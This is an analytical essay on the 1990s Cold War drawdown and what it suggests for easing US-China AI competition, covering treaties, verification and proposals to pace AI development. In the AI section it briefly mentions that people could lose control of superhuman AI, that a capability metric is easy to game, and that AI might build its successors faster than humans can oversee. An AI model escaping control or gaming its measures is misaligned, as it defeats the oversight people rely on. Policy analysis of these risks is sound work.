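The treaty did not cover the nuclear warheads themselves. Each side could remove them before destroying the missiles, and keep them.

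### Gorbachev's promise of 1988

On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut 500,000 troops within two years. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* put Soviet strength at 5,096,000, which made this a cut of about 10 percent, and asked whether he would disband combat units or construction brigades. Senior Italian officials complained to an American envoy that defense spending would be hard to maintain because the public felt the threat was fading, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018).

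American intelligence agencies checked Gorbachev's promises at roughly the halfway point. The table uses figures from the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989).

| Promised cut | Amount | Detected by September 1, 1989 | Share done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks in eastern Europe | 5,300 | up to 2,800 | about half |
| All tanks west of the Urals | 10,000 | 1,600 | 16% |
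| Artillery west of the Urals | 8,500 | 1,400 | 16% |
| Combat aircraft west of the Urals | 800 | 530 | 66% |

The first two rows differ so much because most of the tanks withdrawn from eastern Europe went to units or bases inside the Soviet Union, where they replaced older models. In January 1989 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev said that all the withdrawn tanks would be destroyed, but by May the chief of the General Staff was reserving the right to keep them.

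Although nothing obliged Gorbachev to carry out the withdrawal he had promised, the National Intelligence Council judged that it was real. It expected Soviet forces in eastern Europe to shrink from 30 divisions to 24 and to lose much of their ability to attack. It thought Gorbachev wanted to calm the West, slow NATO's own efforts, reach a treaty on conventional forces and relieve the Soviet economy, all of which gave him reason to keep his word.

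### The treaties of 1990 and 1991

The CFE treaty made part of the drawdown legally binding. NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990, and it allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, with similar ceilings for artillery, armored vehicles, aircraft and attack helicopters. Because the ceilings were equal and the Warsaw Pact had far more weapons, most of the weapons that had to be destroyed were on the eastern side.

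Before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, its army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. This was legal but angered Western governments. However, a tank in Siberia could not take part in a surprise attack on West Germany, the danger that had kept so many American troops in Europe.

START I, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. It also required both sides to exchange data from missile test flights and accept inspections. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later. Neither START I nor the CFE treaty had taken effect by then, so most of the destruction they required took place after the dissolution.

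### The matching withdrawals of autumn 1991

START I had taken more than a decade to negotiate. The next round of cuts took eight days.

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup failed after three days, but it alarmed Bush's advisers, who doubted that anyone had been in firm control of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On September 27 Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its short-range ground-launched nuclear weapons, remove tactical ones from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He would do this whether or not Moscow followed. On October 5 Gorbachev announced similar steps, along with a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

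Bidgood and Revill (2026) describe each side's reasons in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Bush faced a growing deficit and had asked whether the military could do anything to save money. The Navy was already interested in removing nuclear Tomahawk missiles from surface ships. In Moscow, many senior officials doubted that Bush's offer was genuine and had to hear arguments for accepting it. Cost may have been one of those arguments. An official in the Communist Party's defense industry department estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11,033 million roubles. Gorbachev's advisers also considered giving up nuclear bombers altogether, but the defense minister, a former air force officer, refused.

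Koch (2018) reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction in so short a time. The National Security Archive (2016) calls the combined effect "real disarmament at lightning speed". In exchange for that speed, neither side had a right to inspect anything. Corin notes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the promises were only politically binding and that nobody could verify them. They were believable mainly because each government had its own reasons for wanting the weapons gone.

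The National Security Archive (2008) argues that the cuts could have started sooner, because Gorbachev was ready for rapid progress in December 1988 and Bush lost at least a year by pausing to review policy. Soviet documents support the claim that Gorbachev was ready. Whether the pause lost a year is harder to judge, because even in 1991, when the Soviet generals had lost much of their power to resist, Gorbachev still had to win them over.

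### How far Russian military spending fell

Russia's first post-Soviet government cut weapons orders by roughly two-thirds in 1992 alone. The Pentagon took about twelve years to cut procurement by the same proportion. *No Turning Back* (Gaddy 1996), a Brookings Institution article that uses Russian government data, reports that by 1995 Russian arms makers produced barely one-ninth of their 1990 output. The Russian armed forces shrank from about 2.7 million people in 1992 to about 1.2 million at the end of the decade.

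Total spending is much less certain. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Russia spent less than a tenth as much in 1998 as the Soviet Union had in 1988, but the Soviet figure is not well known. The published Soviet defense budget for 1988 was about 20 billion roubles. In 1989 Gorbachev gave a figure of 77 billion, and Western analysts thought even that was too low. The CIA estimated the military's share of the economy at 15 to 17 percent, while some outside economists put it above 20 percent.

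Soviet planners also set prices without much regard to cost, so there is no reliable way to convert the sums into dollars. For example, Bidgood and Revill put the savings from Gorbachev's measures of October 1991 at $262.7 million, which implies an exchange rate of 42 roubles to the dollar. At the Soviet commercial rate of about 1.7, the same roubles would have been worth more than $6 billion.

After 1991, high inflation also made annual budgets almost meaningless, and the finance ministry often failed to pay out what parliament had approved. Russia was only part of the former Soviet Union, so its spending was not directly comparable with earlier Soviet spending. Counts of weapons and soldiers avoid most of these problems, and they clearly show that the drawdown was far steeper than in the West.

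### Why the arms plants could not convert

The Soviet central government began converting military industry to civilian production in 1988, well before the Soviet Union collapsed. *Conversion of Military Industry to Civilian Production in the USSR* (1992), a study for the Pentagon, found that the policy aimed to preserve as much of the arms industry as possible, especially its researchers, skilled workers and managers. Plants added civilian products while keeping the ability to return to weapons production. The study judged this approach easy to reverse and economically wasteful.

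People disagreed about what the plants were worth. Kuznetsov, writing in the journal *Demokratizatsiya*, describes one camp that saw them as Russia's best hope for growth and another that thought they could make almost nothing the world would buy. He notes that Soviet prices were so arbitrary that either side could find statistics to support its view.

Gaddy uses those prices to explain the failure. Under central planning, a defense plant got the best workers, materials and equipment regardless of what they might have produced elsewhere. It could make a decent refrigerator because its accounts never showed the refrigerator's real cost. Once suppliers could charge market prices and workers could leave, the plants lost that advantage, and imported refrigerators were better. Civilian output at the plants held fairly steady through 1993, then fell at least as fast as weapons output.

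Exports saved only a few plants. Russia sold $1.7 billion of arms abroad in 1994, partly from old stocks. Gaddy calculated that even $4 billion a year in exports would employ only about a fifth of the people who had once made arms for export. Foreign companies were investing perhaps $10 million to $20 million a year in the whole sector.

In a market economy many of the plants would have closed. By the spring of 1995 the authorities had declared more than 200 defense enterprises and institutes insolvent, but had not made any formally bankrupt. The plants ran their workers' housing, clinics and schools, so closing one could shut down much of a town. Gaddy thought the greatest waste was that people left faster than the plants gave up buildings and machines. Former defense workers who wanted to start businesses could not get the equipment standing idle in their old workshops.

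His account probably puts too much weight on the plants themselves. The whole Russian economy shrank by around 40 percent in these years, so few manufacturers of any kind would have found enough customers. American contractors had little success with civilian products either, even in a growing economy. *Reevaluating U.S. Defense Conversion Assistance to Russia* (2013) cites a study for General Dynamics which found that 80 percent of defense contractors' commercial acquisitions lost money. Kapstein, in *Economic Conversion in Perspective*, concludes that converting individual plants has generally failed. He finds that governments do better by keeping up demand and helping workers retrain, but Russia in the 1990s could not afford to do either.

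### Nunn-Lugar

As it collapsed, the bankrupt Soviet Union posed a new kind of danger because it left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, with thousands of unpaid people guarding or maintaining them. In November 1991 Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons.

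The Nunn-Lugar program received about $400 million a year for most of the 1990s, less than 0.2 percent of the Pentagon's budget. It paid for cranes, cutting tools, secure railcars and contractors who blew up missile silos. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. By the time Russia let the original agreement lapse in 2013, Senator Richard Lugar's office counted more than 7,600 warheads deactivated, and more than 900 land-based missiles, about 500 silos, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines destroyed.

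"Deactivated" means that crews had removed the warheads from their missiles and bombers. Russia then dismantled the warheads without American inspectors watching. The figures for silos and submarines are better evidence of disarmament, since a silo reduced to a flooded crater is hard to turn back into a launcher.

Critics in Congress objected that the aid let Russia spend its own money on new weapons. That is true of almost any aid, but the sums were small, and START I already required Russia to destroy many of these launchers. Without the money, Russia would probably have destroyed them later and less safely. The program also depended on the treaty, because START I specified what had to be destroyed and gave Americans the right to verify the destruction.

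### The science centers

In 1992 Russian police stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed that year to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which opened in 1994 and paid former weapons researchers to work on civilian projects. A similar center opened in Kyiv. American weapons laboratories kept most of their funding, but former Soviet laboratories were sometimes months behind on wages, so even a small grant could keep a researcher from leaving the country. Over two decades the Moscow center spent more than $800 million on projects that involved over 70,000 people.

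The best evidence on whether this worked is a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in *International Security* in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants had no such association. But the grants were not given out at random, and scientists might not act as they said they would if they received an actual offer.

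GAO was more critical of a related program run by the Department of Energy. In 2007 GAO reported that more than half of the people paid by the projects it reviewed had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and some were too young to have worked for the Soviet Union.

Few weapons experts are known to have sold their skills abroad. In one possible case, a 2011 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency described strong signs that an expert from another country's nuclear weapons program had helped Iran with explosives. News reports identified him as a former Soviet researcher, who denied working on weapons. No one can say how many others would have left without the grants. Russia announced its withdrawal from the Moscow center in 2010, and the center later moved to Kazakhstan.

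### The hidden biological program

The Soviet Union had supposedly eliminated its biological weapons long before the drawdown. President Richard Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969, without waiting for other countries. Bidgood and Revill report that his advisers saw little military use for them because the United States had more reliable nuclear weapons. His decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspections.

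The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program. In the early 1970s the government created Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and medicines but secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists believed them.

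The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, reached the United States in 1992 and later estimated that the whole program had employed about 60,000 people. Gorbachev's government was still lying about the program while it allowed American inspectors to live outside the gates of the missile plant at Votkinsk.

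Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end the program. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its military sites. Nunn-Lugar money later paid to take apart a huge anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, but the factory was in Kazakhstan, whose government wanted it dismantled. In recent years the State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive program, which Russia denies.

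The risk of getting caught is too simple an explanation for why the Soviet government kept other arms treaties but broke the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspections might have missed a good deal even if the convention had allowed them, because a biological laboratory looks much like a vaccine plant. But the case does show that Gorbachev's sincerity about missiles and tanks was no guide to what other parts of his state were doing.

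### Agreement or collapse?

Gaddy called Russia's economic weakness "an unexpected benefit" for Western security. How much of the Western peace dividend rested on it?

The dates suggest that much of the peace dividend did not depend on the Soviet Union's dissolution. Congress passed the fiscal 1992 defense budget shortly before the dissolution, and by then more than half of the 1985 to 1998 decline in the Pentagon's budget had already occurred. Bush had announced the 25 percent cut in forces in August 1990, when the Soviet Union still had several million troops. He could do so because Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe, and American intelligence could count them as they left. Deficits also added pressure for cuts, as they had since 1985.

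The collapse allowed the cuts to go further and last longer. The Base Force, planned while the Soviet Union still existed, would have kept twelve active Army divisions, and the Bottom-Up Review reduced that to ten. More important, the West could stop worrying about how quickly Moscow might reverse course, which was why Wolfowitz had wanted to cut slowly. Moscow's arms industry was producing a ninth of its old output, and this reassured the West more than any signed agreement could.

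The effects of the agreements and the Soviet collapse are hard to separate completely, since economic trouble was one reason Gorbachev sought agreements. The agreements and withdrawals did not contribute much to the collapse. Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that Bush's nuclear withdrawals did not topple the Soviet Union, which was "unraveling anyway". A reasonable estimate is that agreements and visible withdrawals made a dividend of roughly the Base Force's size possible, and that the collapse added the rest. A Russian recovery could reverse the part that depended on Russian weakness.

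### What is left of the treaties in 2026

Russia suspended the CFE treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The right to inspect under the INF Treaty had ended eighteen years earlier. Russia said it would not be the first to deploy such missiles again, but that moratorium has since ended.

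New START, which replaced START I, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, leaving what Albertson (2026) calls a "hollow shell". The State Department still found that Russia had stayed close to the limits through 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits. Liang's (2026) *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that President Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year, but Washington never formally replied.

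On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and their statement contained no steps toward limits. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that, in a small change, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

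The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force but has no inspectors. Albertson expects it and the chemical weapons ban to be the next agreements to disappear unless governments change course quickly.

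## What the 1990s suggest about winding down competition in AI

While the last Cold War arms treaties were expiring, the United States and China were competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Many Americans call this a race. According to ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told Congress in April 2025 that "we are in a race, and we must win". If the race ends or slows, governments will have to decide what to do with the controls and agencies they built for it, as they did after the Cold War.

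### Who has made the comparison

Writers on AI often draw on the Cold War, but mostly on its earlier decades. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a dangerous technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules. A few examine late Cold War treaties such as the INF Treaty, but the 1990s drawdown is not among the review's subjects.

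People who do discuss the end of the Cold War mostly argue about how to handle China now. H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, credits Reagan's "intensive economic and military pressure" with hastening the Soviet collapse. Boot (2024) quotes this view to dispute it, and thinks myths about the collapse are encouraging mistaken policies toward China. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* credits détente, the deliberate easing of tensions in the 1970s, with preparing the way for the diplomacy of the late 1980s.

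Goldstein and Salib come closer to a plan for ending the AI race. They want the United States and China to jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. American officials considered a similar idea after the Second World War. Kissinger and Allison recall in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that Dean Acheson thought only an international authority with sole possession of nuclear technology could prevent an arms race. The Soviet Union rejected the resulting plan, which it saw as a way to make American dominance permanent.

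Very little published work covers what would happen to AI controls and agencies once the rivalry eased. Any lessons from the drawdown are therefore untested inferences from the 1990s.

### Objections to the analogy

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites three differences between AI and nuclear weapons from Kissinger and Allison. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are driving AI. Nuclear weapons are physical objects made in large plants, while AI is digital. AI also changes so quickly that a limit could be out of date by the time negotiators agree on it.

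Critics cited by Hatz add that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and that nothing has united governments about its dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. It is also hard to learn from any single episode, because nobody can rerun the Cold War to see what else might have happened.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases do not match closely. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry, examples of failed policies, and precedents for bold proposals. Researchers can also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

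The objections are strongest against copying arms treaties. They matter less for the domestic side of a drawdown, because an agency's staff and clients will probably defend it whether it deals with missiles or chips. The 1990s also provide several cases with different results, such as bases that closed and laboratories that stayed open, though all followed the same Soviet retreat.

### What the rivalry has built by late 2026

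The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips under a 2018 law. Before that law, presidents had used emergency powers to control exports since CoCom's last year. On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public.

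The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 President Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name follows a September 29 executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as opening the era of super intelligence.

The government has also begun trying to limit sensitive research. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings.

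| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What could end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US controls on AI chips | In force under a permanent law | A change in the rules, though the power remains unless Congress repeals it |
| China's controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft, but exporters must already register | A decision by the Chinese government |
| Super Intelligence Force | Announced in October | A decision by the president, unless Congress writes it into law |
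| Limits on cryptography research | A government request and the companies' own restrictions | A decision by the agency and the companies |

The newer measures should be easier to end because they have had little time to build up staff and clients. The US Information Agency was 46 years old when it closed, and closing it required a determined committee chairman and a department willing to absorb its work. Chip controls are likely to last longest because the law behind them has no end date.

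Some of what governments have built, such as hotlines and audits, would be worth keeping after the AI race ended, because an AI system can fail dangerously without any rivalry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, welcomes a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). On September 29 Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

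### When would the rivalry be over?

The Cold War ended with visible events, such as the opening of the Berlin Wall and the dissolution of the Soviet Union. It is much harder to say what would end an AI race. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks what it means to lead in AI: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that no lead in AI will last, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes seriously the possibility that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate the others. But it warns that people might lose control of such a system, in which case no country would have won.

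It would be unsound to plan on a Soviet-style collapse in China either. According to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, the Soviet economy fell behind during the Cold War's technology races. China's economy has held up far better, and the South China Morning Post's *US’ failure to learn Cold War lessons will be to China’s benefit* expresses doubt that Washington has learned why Beijing avoided the Soviet Union's fate.

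Deficits led Congress to start cutting defense in fiscal 1986, while the Cold War was still under way. An AI rivalry with no recognizable end could similarly produce small reductions for other reasons, but governments would probably insist on being able to reverse them.

### Private money

During the Cold War, Congress could shrink the military by appropriating less. It has no such control over AI development, because companies and their investors pay for much of it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a few companies racing for market share and investors' money. Before going public, Anthropic boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion.

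Better relations with China would not remove this motive, since OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other. To slow them down, Congress would have to regulate or tax private activity, which is usually harder than buying fewer submarines. It could still cut the government's own spending on military AI through the normal budget process.

The mergers of the 1990s suggest that the government could also influence private companies through antitrust policy, which probably gave the Pentagon more influence over the mergers than anything Perry said at dinner. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that some agreements among companies to limit the speed of AI progress would be legally difficult without government support. Officials could decide which agreements to permit, but they would have to make sure that companies did not use them to keep out competitors.

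Investors may tolerate some restraint. On November 30, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that it was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This is weak evidence because it covers only one morning's trading and the delays were short.

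### What could inspectors check?

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can tell a permitted AI model from a banned one. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles.

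Chips are easier to track than software. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who argues that governments could reduce the difficulty of verification to a level they managed with nuclear arms if they focused on hardware and prepared in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues point out that only a few companies can make advanced chips, which gives governments some control over supply. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it.

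Inspectors might therefore be able to confirm that a data center had shut down but not that its owner had deleted a model. The INF Treaty had a similar gap, since it required each side to destroy missiles but let it keep the warheads. That gap was tolerable because a warhead needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver it, whereas someone with a copy of a model needs only another set of chips to run it.

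Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. He calls this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes station in banks. The closest Cold War equivalent is the American team that lived outside the missile plant at Votkinsk. But those inspectors worked for the rival government, while Amodei's example is METR, an American testing organization. Beijing would have little reason to trust METR's findings, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to give Chinese officials an employee's access.

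Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety, which Hatz also reviews, suggests why this would be difficult. The United States needed close technical cooperation and a lot of trust to share complex safety technology with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, because each side risked revealing secrets.

Governments can sometimes reduce their arsenals without inspections. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of nuclear weapons in 1991 with no right to inspect each other's withdrawals, because each wanted the weapons gone anyway. By analogy, an unverified promise about AI would be most believable if breaking it would endanger the country that made it, as with a promise not to let AI systems control nuclear launches.

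Restraint also has to be easy to recognize. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. In 1989, American intelligence could at least count the Soviet tanks leaving eastern Europe.

### Civilian uses that continue

Many defense plants had nothing to sell to civilians, so governments struggled to find new work for them. AI companies already sell most of their products to civilians. A data center that stopped serving the military could serve hospitals or banks the next day, and its engineers would not need retraining. AI workers would mostly avoid the painful adjustment that defense workers went through in Los Angeles and New England.

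Converting AI data centers to civilian use would do little to reduce a country's capabilities. Soviet arms plants that added civilian products could easily go back to making weapons. A data center would be even easier to convert back, and its civilian work would keep improving the technology in the meantime.

A peace dividend from AI would differ from the one in the 1990s because few engineers or factories would become free for other work; most already do civilian work. The gains would come from selling chips to former rivals, publishing research that governments now restrict, and spending longer on safety tests. The closest precedent is the relaxation of CoCom's controls in 1990 and 1991, which let companies export computers they were already making.

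### Four instruments from the 1990s

The 1990 budget agreement limited defense spending, and Congress could use a similar cap for federal spending on military AI. A cap on private AI development would have to limit something else, such as the computing power that companies use to train a model. Such a cap would weaken over time. Suppose a law allows 100 units of computing power per model, and better methods halve the computing needed for any given result each year. After $t$ years, the permitted 100 units would achieve what originally took

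$$100 \times 2^t$$

units. After four years that is 1,600 units, so the law would have to halve the limit every year just to hold capabilities steady. A fixed dollar cap on defense tightens instead, because of inflation.

Congress was able to close military bases by voting on them as a package, because members whose bases were not on the list could outvote those who lost one. The same method could help close federal AI offices, laboratories or data centers if these were ever spread over many districts. It would also need the rule that closures go ahead unless Congress stops them. The Aspin-Brown commission had no such rule, and most of its advice had little effect.

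A package would work differently between the United States and China, because neither country can outvote the other. A joint list of controls to lift could still let each government offer concessions it would refuse to make one at a time. But both would have to gain from the whole list, and a commission could not force either to accept it.

Laws that expire make a legislature decide whether it still wants a power. Congress could put an end date on any new authority to restrict AI research, and on the chip controls. When the 1979 export law lapsed, presidents kept its controls in force for most of a quarter-century by declaring emergencies, so an AI law would also have to bar the president from doing the same. Expiry can also remove useful restraints, as when New START ended on schedule in February 2026 with nothing ready to replace it. End dates therefore suit secrecy rules and trade restrictions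 better than safety-testing requirements.

Paying weapons scientists to do civilian research worked in the former Soviet Union partly because their own institutes had stopped paying them reliably. The Moscow science center spent about $11,000 per participant over two decades, which would not tempt an engineer at a prosperous AI company. Grants could still help if a government closed a military AI program or banned a line of research. For example, cryptographers who stopped trying to break codes could work on stronger ones.

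Such a program should check that the people it pays have dangerous skills, given GAO's criticism of the related American program. It also could not recover knowledge that had already left. Unlike a Soviet weapons designer, who could work for only one employer at a time, a stolen AI model can run in many places at once.

The American nuclear laboratories got more generous terms, keeping their funding in return for accepting an end to explosive tests. Governments could likewise pay for safety research at AI companies that accept limits. The laboratories' history suggests that this would secure the companies' cooperation but save no money, and that the companies would come to expect the payments.

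### Slowing down during the rivalry

After a threat recedes, a drawdown reduces what a country has already built. The main AI proposals of 2026 would instead control how quickly companies build more while the rivalry continues, an approach called "pacing".

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would have to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' letter, July | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | The US government, with others |
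| Amodei's plan, November | Require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, let the government block risky training, and delay the use of a much stronger model to build the next | Congress |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November | Set evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, to be passed only with adequate safeguards | AI companies |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in November | Agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks | G20 governments |

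More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Their immediate concern was AI that helps build its successors. Amodei shares this concern and thinks the process could move too fast for people to understand and control the results. He wants the law to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days.

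Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that companies can build AI safely if they take enough care. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI would limit AI capabilities directly. Unlike a cap on computing, such a limit would not weaken as methods improve, but it requires a way to measure capability. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

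Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the Manchester Compact on November 30, and Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. Of the four proposals, it is the least specific about speed. But it would involve governments outside the United States, which American laws and company agreements cannot bind.

None of these proposals would require a company to give up a model it already has. They are more like the SALT I agreement of 1972 than the 1990s drawdown, because SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. Pacing would probably also add institutions, including evaluators inside companies and officials to enforce the waits. A later drawdown would have to separate the institutions that make AI safer from those that exist only to stay ahead of China.

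Amodei's plan mixes the two, calling for cooperation with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry reacted angrily to the September version. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that binds both countries. The plan for an international atomic authority failed over much the same complaint about permanent inferiority. The conventional forces treaty of 1990 set equal ceilings, which were easier for both alliances to justify.

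### Is restraint before victory safe?

Sobolik's *Learning the Right Lessons from the Cold War* concludes from the American struggle with the Soviet Union that Washington should outcompete Beijing instead of cooperating with it. On this view, the peace dividend came from winning, and a country that relaxes too early may never get one. Amodei partly agrees, since he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) is more open to slowing down, but only if Washington makes sure that China does too.

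But the dates of the drawdown do not support the claim that restraint must wait for victory. Congress had been cutting defense for nearly two years when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Bush announced the 25 percent cut in American forces in 1990 and withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, all before the Soviet Union dissolved. *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) describes a nuclear build-up that stopped suddenly four decades ago, after which both countries made deep cuts.

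These dates are weaker evidence that slowing down in AI would be safe. The United States kept powerful forces and plans to rebuild throughout the early cuts, and it could watch the Soviet army leave eastern Europe. Its rival was also in economic trouble. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race toward AI beyond human ability, but an American slowdown would be riskier if they are wrong.

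The risk also depends on how far ahead the United States is. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, compares current warnings to the false belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in missiles. He argues that people who expect a slowdown to hand China victory misjudge its capabilities. Abiri opposes sacrificing safety on the grounds that American leads disappear within months, which is nearly the opposite of Vagle's reasoning.

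The United States can safely wait if Vagle is right. If Abiri is right, even a short delay could let China catch up, though racing will not produce a lasting lead either. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter of a one-year lead and all of a three-month one. American analysts could settle such questions in 1989 by counting tanks, but for AI they have only imprecise tests of what each country's models can do.
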